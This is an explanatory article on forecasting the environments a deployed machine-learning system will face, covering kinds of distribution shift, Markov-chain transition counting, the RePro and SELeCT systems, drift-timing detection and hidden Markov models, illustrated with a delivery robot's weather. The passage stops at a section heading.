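# Forecasting the environments a deployed AI system will face, and the assumption that past shifts will recur

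## What does it mean to forecast a deployment environment?

A machine-learning system learns from data collected under particular conditions, then runs under conditions that may differ. Forecasting its deployment environment means estimating those later conditions in advance. The problem arises wherever conditions change while a system is in use, such as in hospitals when treatments and patients change, in network security when attacks follow quiet periods, and on the road as the weather varies. The usual methods assume that conditions will keep changing as they have in the past.

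Suppose the makers of a pavement delivery robot train it on video they recorded in one town in September, and the robot starts work in January. At each moment, its input x is the camera image, and its output y is a judgement on whether the stretch ahead is safe to cross at normal speed. Nine-tenths of the footage shows clear weather, one-tenth shows rain and none shows snow.

### Environments and the kinds of shift

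An environment is the set of conditions under which a system runs. Mathematically, it is the joint distribution P(x, y) that those conditions produce, or how often each pair of input x and correct output y occurs. Clear weather, rain and snow, for example, are three different distributions. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses one distribution for calm periods, another for crises, and a random process that switches between them. Other writers call an environment a context, concept, regime or domain.

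A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training and the one in use. The robot's training data contained clear weather and rain in a ratio of nine to one. The January data have a different ratio, so the robot faces a shift even if rain looks exactly as it did in September. These proportions are the environment mix. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a mismatch between training and deployment from a change that happens while the system is running. The robot can face both, since it arrives in a season it wasn't trained on and then the morning's rain freezes at dusk.

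The usual classification of shifts comes from splitting the joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies shifts by which probability distribution changes. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Low winter sun makes dark images more common, for example, but a given image would still get the same label as in September. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. After a storm, branches might block a tenth of the stretches of pavement instead of a fiftieth, but a blocked stretch looks the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. A dark sheen on the pavement might mean water that the robot can roll over in September, but ice in January.

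The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* offers a rule of thumb for choosing between the two milder assumptions: covariate shift is the natural choice when the input causes the output, and label shift when the output causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Concept shift is the hardest to repair because it changes P(y | x), which is what the model was trained to estimate. The type of shift also depends on what counts as input. If the robot is given a thermometer, a sheen at ten degrees and a sheen at minus five are different inputs, each with a stable answer. The concept shift is then a covariate shift, though the robot still has no training examples from below freezing.

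The terminology varies. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and "virtual drift" for a change in P(x) alone. Here, concept shift always means a change in P(y | x). Real weather can cause several kinds of shift at once. Snow, for example, changes the images, the share of impassable stretches and the meaning of some images. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and manageable computation. It notes the criticism that neither is enough for common tasks, and works with a broader class of shifts that arises when one follows the other.

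### Before the change and after it

Forecasting is easy to confuse with three neighbouring activities. The difference lies in what the operator knows when the time comes to act.

A forecaster acts before the environment changes. On Sunday night, the operator has records up to then but no images from Monday, and must still decide which tyres to fit.

Detection starts once data from the new environment begin to arrive, and it tests whether they differ from the old data by more than chance. The Drift Detection Method, one of the most cited procedures in the review by Lu and colleagues, tracks a model's running error rate, which requires someone to supply the correct answers. When the rise in errors passes a warning level, the method starts building a replacement model, and at a higher level it switches to the replacement. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) also describes a detection method, for models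 that predict the paths of moving objects, but this one doesn't need future observations. It predicts the second half of an already observed path from the first half and looks for unusual gradients, which are the adjustments that training on this task would make to the model.

Adaptation means changing the model to suit the new environment, and it too normally needs data from that environment. *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method that selects which past periods to train on. It can concentrate on a new or recurring shift already visible in the latest data, and leave out an unusual period after which the data returned to normal. The method cannot work, according to the paper, when the shift begins only after the forecast starts. Adaptation is harder to distinguish from forecasting when drift is gradual. In *Predictor-corrector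 algorithms for stochastic optimization under gradual distribution shift*, Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) add a term to the update rule that moves the model towards where the data are heading, and they report better results than methods without such a term.

Designing a robust system requires estimating how far the new environment may differ from the old one, but not predicting which environment it will be. The robot's makers could cap its speed at a level that is safe on ice and leave the cap on all year, though this would make deliveries slow in July. *When Environments Shift* (2026), on safe planning for autonomous systems, acknowledges that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. Designers could set it by hand as a safety margin, as control engineers do, but the paper estimates it from test data. For a context without data, it interpolates between nearby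 contexts that have some.

Being able to detect a shift does not mean being able to forecast it. Poudel could tell crisis periods from calm ones by their features in 25 years of global share-index data, but an estimate made from the training period alone showed no significant relation to the losses that followed.

### Which environment, when, and how much of each

"What will the weather be?" can mean at least three things to the robot's operator, and the answers can differ considerably even when they come from the same facts. In a simple example, rain and snow both count as bad weather, one clear day in ten is followed by a bad day, and three bad days in ten are followed by a clear one. Today is clear.

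A forecast can cover which environment comes next, when the change will come, or what mix of environments a longer period will contain. In this example, the chance that tomorrow is bad is 10%. With the same chance each day, the average wait for the first bad day is ten days. Over a long run, a quarter of all days are bad, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. An operator who uses this long-run share as the risk for tomorrow will overstate it by a factor of two and a half, and one who plans the winter's tyre order from tomorrow's 10% will order too few. The central issue in Poudel is the same discrepancy, between the share of crises in a long training record and the chance of a crisis at the next step.

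A forecaster can have an answer to one of these questions and nothing useful to say about another. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) models data whose distribution stays the same for a while and then jumps. In the simplest version, the jumps follow a Poisson process, so they arrive at a fixed average rate, and a long quiet spell makes a jump neither more nor less likely. Each jump adds an independent random amount to the parameters of the distribution. A forecaster can say how many jumps to expect in a year, but has no list of familiar environments from which to predict the next one.

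A forecaster also has to decide how finely to divide environments. Cloud cover changes by the hour and alters every image, but the correct speed for the robot changes only when the ground does. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) simulates a choice between two options whose payoffs share a large, erratic common component. Both payoffs swing wildly over 1,000 periods, but the better option changes only five times. In the simulations, the difficulty of the task tracked how fast the two options moved relative to each other and hardly responded to the common swings. So forecasting everything about the environment may be impossible, but it may also be unnecessary if the changes that would alter the right decision are predictable.

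### What has to stay the same

Forecasting requires some assumption that links old data to new. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with an extreme case in which the images stay the same but, from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. No classifier trained before the switch can handle it, because nothing in the images reveals it. The table lists possible assumptions from very strong ones to ones that require almost nothing, again using the robot's weather as the example.

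| Assumption | What stays the same | Chance of bad weather tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, identically distributed data | The distribution of each observation, with no observation informative about another | 25%, whatever today is like |
| Stationary process | The joint distribution of any run of observations, whenever the run starts | 25% for someone who has not looked outside; otherwise it depends on recent days, in the same way at any date |
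| Constant transition rule | The probability of each next environment given the present one | 10% after a clear day, 70% after a bad one |
| Changing transition rule | At most the way in which the rule itself changes | 10% after a clear day this year, perhaps 15% next year |

Learning theory assumes by default that data are independent and identically distributed, which leaves nothing to forecast except how often each environment occurs. That assumption is plainly false for weather. A forecaster who looks out of the window has an advantage only because they can replace the long-run 25% chance of rain with 10% if today is dry or 70% if it is rainy.

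A stationary process allows that kind of dependence. Wibowo and colleagues state the strict definition: for any set of times t₁, …, tₖ and any offset τ,

P(Z_t₁, …, Z_tₖ) = P(Z_t₁₊τ, …, Z_tₖ₊τ)

where Z_t is the observation at time t. The word misleads people, because a stationary process need not stand still. Picture a thousand robots in a thousand towns, each town with its own weather but the same probabilities, and start 250 of them in bad weather. The next day about a tenth of the 750 clear towns turn bad and seven-tenths of the 250 bad ones stay bad, which makes 75 plus 175, or 250 again. The lecture notes *Stationary distributions* use a similar thousand chains to make the point that the distribution over states stays the same while each chain keeps moving. About 250 robots are in bad weather on any given day, though not the same 250.

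Min and Russo warn that "nonstationary" has two meanings. Researchers on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with uncertain payoffs) call an environment nonstationary if its state may change over time. In probability theory, a process is nonstationary if one could predict differences between times in advance, such as lower rewards at night than by day. The weather in the thousand towns is nonstationary in the bandit sense but stationary in the probability-theory sense.

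A constant transition rule is a weaker assumption than stationarity. Every stationary process has a constant rule, provided the rule may depend on the whole past rather than only the present state, but a process with a constant rule need not be stationary. Suppose all thousand robots are launched on a day when every town is clear. The expected share in bad weather is then zero on the first day, 10% on the second, 16% on the third and 19.6% on the fourth, and it keeps rising towards 25%. The process is not stationary, because the distribution of the data changes every day, even though the two probabilities that generate it stay the same. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, the rate of the jumps and the distribution of their sizes are also fixed, but the random amounts accumulate, so the data may never settle into a long-run mix.

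Forecasting is possible when the rule behind the shifts stays the same, even if the data shift constantly, because a long enough record of shifts reveals the rule. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct answer is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times, so the distribution shifts at every step. A learner that ignores time sees an even split of ones and zeros and does no better than chance. A learner that alternates between two predictors approaches an error of 20%, the lowest possible, however far ahead it predicts.

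Random switching is harder to forecast. In another of their examples, a two-state system changes state with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stays put. The best forecast is wrong 10% of the time at one step ahead, 18% at two steps and about 45% at ten, approaching the 50% of a coin toss. So even when the rule is constant and perfectly known, it supports forecasts only over a limited horizon. How fast they get worse depends on the transition matrix, the table of transition probabilities.

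Whether a rule counts as constant depends on what the description of the present includes. A clear day in January is more likely to precede snow than a clear day in July, so a rule based only on today's weather changes with the calendar. If the description also includes the month, the rule may well be constant from one year to the next. Min and Russo similarly recommend treating the predictable difference between day and night as part of the observed context. This approach fails for changes that do not repeat, such as a warming climate or a move to another town.

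If the rule itself changes, a forecaster has to predict the transition probabilities before using them. *STRIDE* (2026) tracks how the observed frequencies of transitions change from one period to the next, extrapolates that path, and derives future transition probabilities from it. For the robot, this would mean noticing that the chance of a bad day after a clear one had risen from 6% to 8% to 10% over three winters, and planning for 12% in the fourth. The forecaster is now assuming that the trend in the transition probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves, stays constant, and three winters are not much evidence for a trend.

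## How does a Markov chain predict the next environment?

As long as the transition probabilities stay constant, forecasting the next environment takes little more than a record of past ones and some counting. The usual tool is a Markov chain, a random process that moves among a fixed list of states, here environments. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the present state contains everything useful for predicting the next one:

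P(Eₜ₊₁ = j | Eₜ = i, Eₜ₋₁, …, E₁) = P(Eₜ₊₁ = j | Eₜ = i) = pᵢⱼ

where Eₜ is the environment at step t and pᵢⱼ is the transition probability from i to j. If the property holds, an operator of the delivery robot who sees that today is clear learns nothing more from hearing that yesterday was clear too. Real weather often breaks this, since the third wet day in a row may be more likely to lead to a fourth than the first was to lead to a second. The standard repair is to put more into the state, for instance the last two days instead of one, but the table then grows quickly. Six environments need 30 independent probabilities with a memory of one step (six rows with five free entries each) and 180 with a memory of two.

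A Markov chain also needs environments to recur. If they never did, each row of the transition matrix would be based on at most one observation and would never be needed again. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025), a paper on forecasting time series as the data arrive, defines recurring drift as a change in the environment followed by a later return to the original one.

### Counting transitions

Yang, Wu and Zhu (2006), in *Mining in Anticipation for Concept Change*, explain the method with a history of seasons that the occasional hurricane interrupts. Autumn followed summer three times and a hurricane followed summer twice. If nᵢⱼ is the number of times that j followed i, the estimate of each transition probability is its share of the row:

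p̂ᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ

The estimated probability of moving from summer to autumn is 3/5 = 0.6, and the estimated probability of moving from summer to a hurricane is 2/5 = 0.4. These are maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning they make the observed record as probable as possible.

With only five summers, an exact 95% confidence interval around the 0.6 estimate runs from about 0.15 to 0.95, which is too wide to show whether autumn or a hurricane is more likely to follow summer. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 370 summers. A forecaster with daily data collects transitions faster, but transitions out of rare environments still accumulate slowly, and those environments are often the ones that matter.

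Counting also gives a probability of zero to any transition that has not happened yet. A common remedy is add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every cell before dividing. The season history has six known states, so the summer row gains six imaginary observations in addition to its five real ones.

| After summer | Times observed | Plain estimate | With add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
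| Autumn | 3 | 0.60 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| Hurricane | 2 | 0.40 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| Each of the other four states | 0 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

The four transitions that never occurred now share 36% of the probability, the same as autumn. One of them is from summer to summer, which is impossible in a record that lists only changes. With so little data, the imaginary observations outnumber the real ones, and the forecast depends more on the smoothing than on the weather. Adding a tenth of an observation to each cell instead would give autumn a probability of 0.55 and each unseen successor just under 0.02. With 500 real summers in the same proportions, even add-one smoothing would give each unseen transition only 0.2%. No constant can give a seventh environment any probability, because the table has no column for it.

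### Several steps ahead

In the season history, summer follows spring with probability 0.8. The chance that a hurricane comes two changes after spring is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, given that a hurricane can only be reached through summer. If there were several routes, the forecaster would work out this product for each and add them up:

pᵢⱼ(2) = Σₖ pᵢₖ pₖⱼ

This sum is the rule for multiplying a matrix by itself, so if P is the transition matrix, the entries of P² are the two-step forecasts for all pairs of environments. Similarly, the entries of Pⁿ are the forecasts n steps ahead.

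The robot's weather, with its 10% chance of turning bad and 30% chance of clearing up, shows how fast such forecasts fade. Multiplying out the powers of this small matrix gives a simple formula for the chance of bad weather n days from now:

- after a clear day, 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.6ⁿ
- after a bad day, 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6ⁿ

The risk five days ahead is 23% or 31%, depending on today's state, and at ten days the two forecasts differ by less than one percentage point. The difference between them is multiplied by 0.6 each day. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix (the largest is always 1), and in a two-state chain it equals the sum of the two probabilities of staying put, minus one. A value near 1 means that environments last and today's state stays informative for a long time, while a value of 0 means that the next environment doesn't depend on the present one. The two-state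 system of De Silva and colleagues, which switches with probability 0.9, has a value of −0.8. Its forecasts alternate between the two states at every step, but the effect of the starting state fades more slowly than in the robot's chain.

Both weather forecasts converge to 25%, the long-run mix. The long-run mix is the list of shares π that one more step leaves unchanged, π = πP. For the seasons, suppose that the remaining 0.2 probability after spring goes to a flood, and that floods always lead to summer, hurricanes to autumn, autumn to winter, and winter to spring. Each cycle through the year then includes each of the four seasons once and, on average, 0.2 floods and 0.4 hurricanes, for a total of 4.6 steps. Hurricanes make up 0.4 / 4.6, or 8.7%, of those steps.

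The forecasts converge to this mix only if every environment can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not move through them in a fixed cycle. Without floods and hurricanes, each of the four seasons would still account for a quarter of the visits, but the forecasts would never converge to those shares, because a hundred changes after spring it would certainly be spring again.

The 8.7% is a share of visits, whereas an environment mix is a share of time or of cases. If each season lasts 90 days and each flood or hurricane lasts a week, hurricanes take up 2.8 days of an average 364-day cycle, or 0.8% of the time. A developer who read the 8.7% as a share of time and built the training set to match would overrepresent hurricanes by a factor of eleven. Before using any transition matrix, a forecaster has to find out whether each step represents a change of environment or a fixed interval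 of time.

### RePro: choosing a model from the matrix

Yang and colleagues built a system, RePro, that acts on these forecasts. It works on data streams, in which examples arrive one after another and a classifier has to label each as it comes. RePro stores a classifier for every environment, or concept, it has met, together with the order in which the concepts appeared, and it uses the counts to choose a replacement when the present classifier begins to fail:

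1. It looks up the concept that has most often followed the one just ended, and puts the stored classifier for that concept to work at once.
2. If several successors are about equally likely, it tries their classifiers on the most recent examples and keeps the one that performs best.
3. If no stored classifier suits the new data, it trains a new one and adds the new concept to the history.

RePro forecasts which concept comes next but not when. It still has to detect the change, so it makes the same early mistakes as any other system that waits for errors to build up. The forecast saves the time needed to gather new examples and train on them.

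That saving depends on how long concepts last. Yang and colleagues compared RePro with methods that learn from recent data, including CVFDT, which updates a decision tree as a stream changes. Some of their error rates for CVFDT are higher than those its developers had published. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the longer streams in the original tests, where many more examples arrived after the new tree had become stable, and the tree labelled those correctly. A stored classifier helps most when an environment ends soon after a system that starts from nothing would have learned it. They concede that prediction fails when concepts change too fast to be learned.

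The history is only useful if RePro recognises a returning concept. Suppose it classified the second and fifth summers as a new concept. The five transitions out of summer would then be split into two rows, of three and two observations. If the hurricanes happened to follow the second and fifth summers, each row would seem to predict its successor perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore measure conceptual equivalence, comparing a newly learned concept with the stored ones before adding an entry to the history.

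Yang and colleagues tested RePro on concepts whose order ranged from random to deterministic. With three concepts in random order, even a prediction based on the exact transition probabilities is right only half the time, so RePro has to rely on comparing classifiers on recent data. If the order is fixed, one full round fills the transition matrix and every later prediction is right. They also ran RePro on 36 streams of real data and judged it an advisable approach overall. The relevant evidence for a new application is how predictable the order of its own environments has been.

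### SELeCT: combining the matrix with new data

RePro consults its matrix only when something has gone wrong. Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts*, describe a system called SELeCT that reconsiders the choice after every example. It stores a classifier and a statistical summary for each concept, and ranks the concepts by Bayes' rule:

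probability of concept j ∝ prior of j × likelihood of the recent data under j

The prior comes from the transition counts. The likelihood measures how closely the latest window of data matches the summary of concept j. Suppose summer has just ended, with priors of 0.6 for autumn and 0.4 for a hurricane, and the latest readings are ten times as likely in a hurricane as in autumn. The probability of a hurricane is then 4 / (4 + 0.6), or about 87%. A concept with a prior of zero would have a posterior probability of zero whatever the data, so SELeCT gives every stored concept a minimum prior, which serves the same purpose as smoothing.

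SELeCT keeps two transition matrices. One counts transitions while a drift detector finds the data stable, and the other counts them while it finds the data changing. A concept usually continues from one example to the next, so in a single matrix the thousands of steps without a change would outweigh the few real changes. SELeCT switches to another concept only after a statistical test shows that the other concept has been more probable over a run of recent examples, which keeps a few odd readings from making it switch back and forth.

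Halstead and colleagues compared SELeCT with several systems on seven datasets, four of them real. The most similar system was FiCSUM, which summarises concepts in the same way but searches its store only after a drift alarm. They measured accuracy with kappa, which is 0 for a classifier no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On TREE, a synthetic dataset in which each concept is a different random decision tree, SELeCT reached a kappa of 0.50 and FiCSUM 0.35. A reference system that was always given the true concept, after a delay of 100 examples, reached 0.56. On the real data, SELeCT's lead ranged from zero, for recordings of spoken Arabic digits, to 0.13, for distinguishing two mosquito species at different temperatures.

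Most of this advantage comes from recognising the present concept and then staying with it, and very little comes from the transition matrix. Halstead and colleagues also ran a version in which every stored concept had the same prior, so that past transitions played no part. Kappa on TREE fell from 0.50 to 0.49, and it fell by no more than 0.02 on any dataset. When they instead removed the test that delays switching, kappa on TREE fell to 0.41. They conclude that the learned prior helps, and on average it does, but the differences in kappa are smaller than the variation between runs.

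The design of the test streams helps explain this. Most contain six concepts that appear three times each, so there are only about 17 transitions from which to estimate a matrix of 36 cells. The order is also only partly predictable. Each concept leads to one of three others with weights of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343, which normalize to probabilities of about 46%, 32% and 22%. A forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly would still pick the wrong successor more than half the time. SELeCT improved when the concepts recurred more often, as one would expect if estimating the matrix takes more data than three rounds provide.

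Recent work also suggests that recognizing a returning environment is useful. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) describes a method that stores examples from past concepts and, when a concept returns, supplies them to a pretrained model for tabular data without retraining it. On 29 real data streams, the method had the highest mean accuracy of the storage policies compared, and it beat a first-in, first-out policy on 24 of them. It relies on environments recurring, but they can recur in any order.

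Halstead and colleagues also tested less regular transitions by replacing a share of the patterned ones with random jumps to any concept. With 0%, 10% and 25% of transitions replaced, SELeCT's kappa on TREE was 0.55, 0.55 and 0.54 (these runs used abrupt changes, which are easier than the mixture behind the 0.50). They take this as evidence that the prior is robust to the true pattern of concepts. But the ablation suggests that the matrix contributes little in the first place. If ignoring it altogether lowers kappa by about 0.01, making it somewhat less accurate can't lower kappa much more.

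More importantly, the test only adds noise to a fixed pattern. Replacing a quarter of the transitions with random jumps changes the transition probabilities but keeps them constant, so counting will still find them given enough data. Counting adjusts slowly when the pattern changes midway. Suppose autumn followed 60 of the first 100 summers, and the true probability then drops to 0.1. If autumn follows two of the next 20 summers, the estimate is 62/120, or about 0.52, which is still far from the truth. The change will also go unnoticed unless someone tests the old transitions against the new ones.

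### When the change will come

A Markov chain that makes a transition at every time step forecasts the timing of changes only crudely, because its chance of leaving an environment is the same at every step, however long that environment has lasted. Suppose the environment changed exactly every 100 steps. A chain fitted by counting past transitions would assign a 1% chance of a change at each step, including both step 5 and step 100. It would also give an environment a 13% chance of lasting beyond 200 steps, although none ever would.

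Huang, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Drift Detection Using Stream Volatility*, used the average rate of past changes to adjust a drift detector. Chen, Koh and Riddle (2016), in *Proactive drift detection*, let the rate vary and treated its variation as a Markov chain whose states are typical intervals between changes. A drift detector marks the change points, a second detector detects shifts in the length of the intervals, and the system stores each stretch of similar intervals as a pattern. It then counts how often each pattern follows another.

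*Using Volatility in Concept Drift Detection and Capturing Recurrent Concept Drift*, a set of slides by Koh, gives an example. The first three changes come 100 steps apart, the next four 300 apart and the last three 400 apart. By the time the intervals reach 400, the system has stored two patterns, intervals around 100 and intervals around 300, and one transition, from the first to the second, with an estimated probability of 1. The next time a run of intervals around 100 ends, the system will predict that the following changes will come about 300 steps apart.

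Chen and colleagues use these forecasts to decide where to look for a change. Their detector, ProSEED, divides a classifier's record of right and wrong answers into blocks and tests for a change at the boundaries between them. Where the forecast probability of a change is low, it merges the neighbouring blocks and skips the test. In simulated streams with 10,000 changes each and abrupt shifts in how often they occurred, ProSEED raised 33 false alarms on average, compared with 213 for SEED, the detector it builds on, and 97 for the older Drift Detection Method. On harder streams, where a moving circle separated the classes, the gap was proportionally narrower, with 271 false alarms for ProSEED, 482 for SEED and 307 for the Drift Detection Method.

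Testing at fewer boundaries reduces false alarms even when the forecast is poor, at the risk of missing real changes, so these counts do not measure the forecast's quality. The streams also followed the kind of cyclic patterns the method is designed to learn. On three real datasets, Koh reports between 1,150 and 2,611 changes but only 20 to 30 shifts in how often changes occurred, which is little data for estimating a transition matrix. The idea remains in use, and *Anticipating to Change* (Cano, Aguiar and Cano, 2026) also proposes a proactive approach to drift in data streams.

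### Beating the persistence forecast

A forecast can be right nearly all the time and still be useless because it never predicts a change. SELeCT's longest test streams have 90,000 examples and at most 18 changes of concept, so always predicting that the next example will come from the same concept as the present one would be right 99.98% of the time. This persistence forecast takes almost no computation, so any other forecast is worth using only if it does better.

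For the robot's weather, a Markov chain's best guess is always the same as the persistence forecast, because the most likely next day is clear after a clear day and bad after a bad day. The two methods are therefore right equally often. The chain's advantage is in its probabilities. A common score for them is the squared difference between the forecast probability of bad weather and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the weather is bad and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better.

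| Forecast | Right guesses | Squared error, all days | On days when the weather changes | On other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (0% after a clear day, 100% after a bad one) | 85% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Long-run mix (25% every day) | 75% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Markov chain (10% after a clear day, 70% after a bad one) | 85% | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Over all days, the chain's error is a fifth lower than persistence's. The improvement comes entirely from the 15% of days on which the weather changes, when persistence is always completely wrong. On the other days persistence is perfect, so the chain can only do worse. The average over all days therefore combines a large gain on a few days with a small loss on many, and the rarer the changes, the less of the gain it shows. Kappa over a whole stream has the same weakness, which is another reason SELeCT's transition matrix seems to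 contribute so little.

Scoring only the days when the weather changes would also be misleading. The long-run mix has the lowest error in the table on those days, because it gives no extra weight to today's weather, but it is the worst forecast overall. Days with a change and days without one need separate scores, shown side by side.

Persistence is always wrong at a change point, so it isn't a useful baseline there. With more than two environments, a transition matrix should be compared with simple ways of guessing the new one, such as choosing at random or always naming the most common environment. In SELeCT's streams with six concepts, a random choice among the other five is right 20% of the time, and the best possible use of the transition probabilities is right about 46% of the time. The transition matrix can therefore add at most about 26 percentage points over random choice, and how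 much of that gain a system achieves can't be determined from kappa for the whole stream.

On steps where the environment doesn't change, the most important measure is how often the forecaster wrongly predicts a change. Suppose a forecaster predicts all 18 changes in a stream of 90,000 examples but also predicts a change on 1% of the steps where none occurs. It makes about 900 false predictions, so only one in 51 of its predictions of change is right. A system that switched models on every such prediction would run the wrong model much of the time.

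## What if the environment cannot be observed?

Counting transitions requires a record of which environment occurred when, and often nobody has one. Snow and rain look different on the delivery robot's camera, but thin ice looks much like wet pavement, and the only sign of it is that the wheels slip more often. The operator then has to infer the hidden environment from data that depend on it.

The standard tool is a hidden Markov model, which has two parts. The first is a Markov chain of environments with a transition matrix, as before, except that nobody can observe the current environment. The second is a set of emission distributions, one per environment, which give the probability of each possible observation in that environment. In the simplest version, each observation depends only on the current environment.

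Suppose environment A is pavement with normal grip and environment B is ice. Each lasts for another minute with probability 0.95. The wheels slip in 80% of minutes on ice and in 20% of minutes on normal pavement.

### Predict, then update

A filter is a procedure that keeps a running belief, meaning the probability of each environment given all the observations so far. It revises the belief every minute in two steps:

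1. Predict: move the old belief forward through the transition matrix, b̄ₜ(j) = Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) pᵢⱼ.
2. Update: multiply each predicted probability by fⱼ(yₜ), the likelihood of the new observation yₜ in that environment, and rescale so that the results sum to 1, bₜ(j) = b̄ₜ(j) fⱼ(yₜ) / Σₖ b̄ₜ(k) fₖ(yₜ).

Suppose the system believes there is ice with probability 0.10. Each minute, ice persists with probability 0.95 and normal pavement turns icy with probability 0.05, so the predicted probability of ice a minute later is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14. Then the wheels slip, which happens with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.2 on normal pavement. The probability of ice rises to 0.14 × 0.8 / (0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.2) = 0.39. If the wheels had not slipped, it would have fallen to 0.04. The forecast for the next minute is 0.39 × 0.95 + 0.61 × 0.05 = 0.40.

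After one slip, normal pavement is still the better guess. A second slip in a row raises the estimated probability of ice to 0.73. To forecast further ahead, the filter repeats the first step without the second, because it has no observations from the future. After one slip, the forecast probability of ice ten minutes ahead is 0.46, close to the long-run probability of one half.

### Learning the transition matrix without labels

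If nobody labels the environments, transitions can't be counted directly, so the Baum–Welch algorithm uses expected counts. It starts with a guess at the transition matrix and the emission distributions, and works out how probable each transition was at each step under that guess. In the minute just described, a change from normal pavement to ice had a probability of 0.13, so the algorithm adds 0.13 to that cell of the table. It also takes later observations into account. If the wheels slip again a minute later, ice becomes a better explanation of the first slip too, and the probability rises from 0.13 to 0.22.

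After going through the whole record, the algorithm divides each cell by its row total, as with ordinary counts:

p̂ᵢⱼ = Σₜ P(Eₜ = i, Eₜ₊₁ = j | y₁, …, y_T) / Σₜ P(Eₜ = i | y₁, …, y_T)

It re-estimates the emission distributions in a similar way and repeats the procedure with the new values until they stop changing. Each round's values make the record at least as probable as the previous round's did. But depending on the first guess, the search can end at a local maximum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a very different set of values would fit better.

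In economics, the approach goes back to Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*. He used an autoregression, an equation that predicts a series from its own past values, with parameters set by a hidden Markov chain. His model of US output has two regimes with different average growth rates, but fluctuations around the average follow the same pattern in both. When Hamilton fitted it to real gross national product (GNP) after the Second World War, the two regimes corresponded to periods of positive and negative growth. He suggested using them as an objective criterion for recessions, and estimated that a typical recession permanently lowers GNP by 3%. The survey *Regime-Switching Models* shows that the filter works the same way for any number of regimes and for several series at once.

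Hamilton's estimates were not robust. In *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, Boldin (1996) applied the same specification to revised GNP data. He got values close to Hamilton's only for the original period, 1952 to 1984, and only from particular starting values. Two other local maxima of the likelihood fitted the data better, and neither divided the years into recessions and expansions. When Boldin extended the period, the maximum near Hamilton's estimates disappeared. The software company Estima reports a similar problem with data up to 2000, and notes that the United States had only one modest recession between 1982 and 2000, which does not fit the estimated model.

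### When the data determine the answer

More data would have helped Boldin choose between the candidates, but sometimes two different models fit even an endless record equally well. A model is identifiable if only one combination of transition matrix and emission distributions could have produced the observations. Observations never determine the names of the environments, because swapping "ice" and "normal pavement" throughout the model leaves every prediction about the wheels unchanged. The results below therefore treat models that differ only in these names as the same model.

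The order of the observations is essential. Suppose the wheels slip in half of all minutes. Ice and normal pavement might be equally common, with slip rates of 80% and 20%, but rates of 70% and 30% would give the same total. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) notes that such mixtures are generally unidentifiable unless one assumes a shape for the emission distributions, and that the time structure of a hidden Markov model removes the problem. When environments last, slips come in clusters, which help distinguish between the possible slip rates. Pairs of consecutive minutes may not be enough, because slip rates that differ more between environments can produce the same number of double slips if the environments are also shorter-lasting. A third consecutive minute can resolve this ambiguity. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) obtains identifiability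 from the distribution of three consecutive observations, for chains in which every environment can lead to every other without a fixed cycle.

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) proves that two conditions are sufficient for identifiability, whatever the shape of the emission distributions.

The transition matrix must have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. With two environments, this only requires the rows to differ, so that the next environment depends on the present one. With three or more, the condition can fail even when the next environment depends on the present one. Suppose frost and fallen leaves both make the pavement slippery, each is equally likely whenever it is slippery, and the same environments follow both with the same probabilities. The data then determine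 only the average of the two emission distributions, not each one separately. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) gives examples of this kind, in which a model with one fewer environment explains the data just as well.

The emission distributions must also be linearly independent, so none of them can be a weighted combination of the others. If the robot records only whether its wheels slipped, at most two distributions can be linearly independent. An environment with a slip rate of 50%, for example, looks like an even mixture of ice and normal pavement. The theorem does not cover three environments unless the robot records more detail, such as how far the wheels slipped.

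In *Nonstationary Time Series Forecasting via Unknown Distribution Adaptation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) show that hidden environments in forecasting are identifiable if they follow a hidden Markov model, and they build a neural network that infers when the distribution shifted. Their proof applies to the Markov chain that produced the past data. If the transition probabilities later change, knowing the old ones is little help.

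### Hidden environments for systems that act

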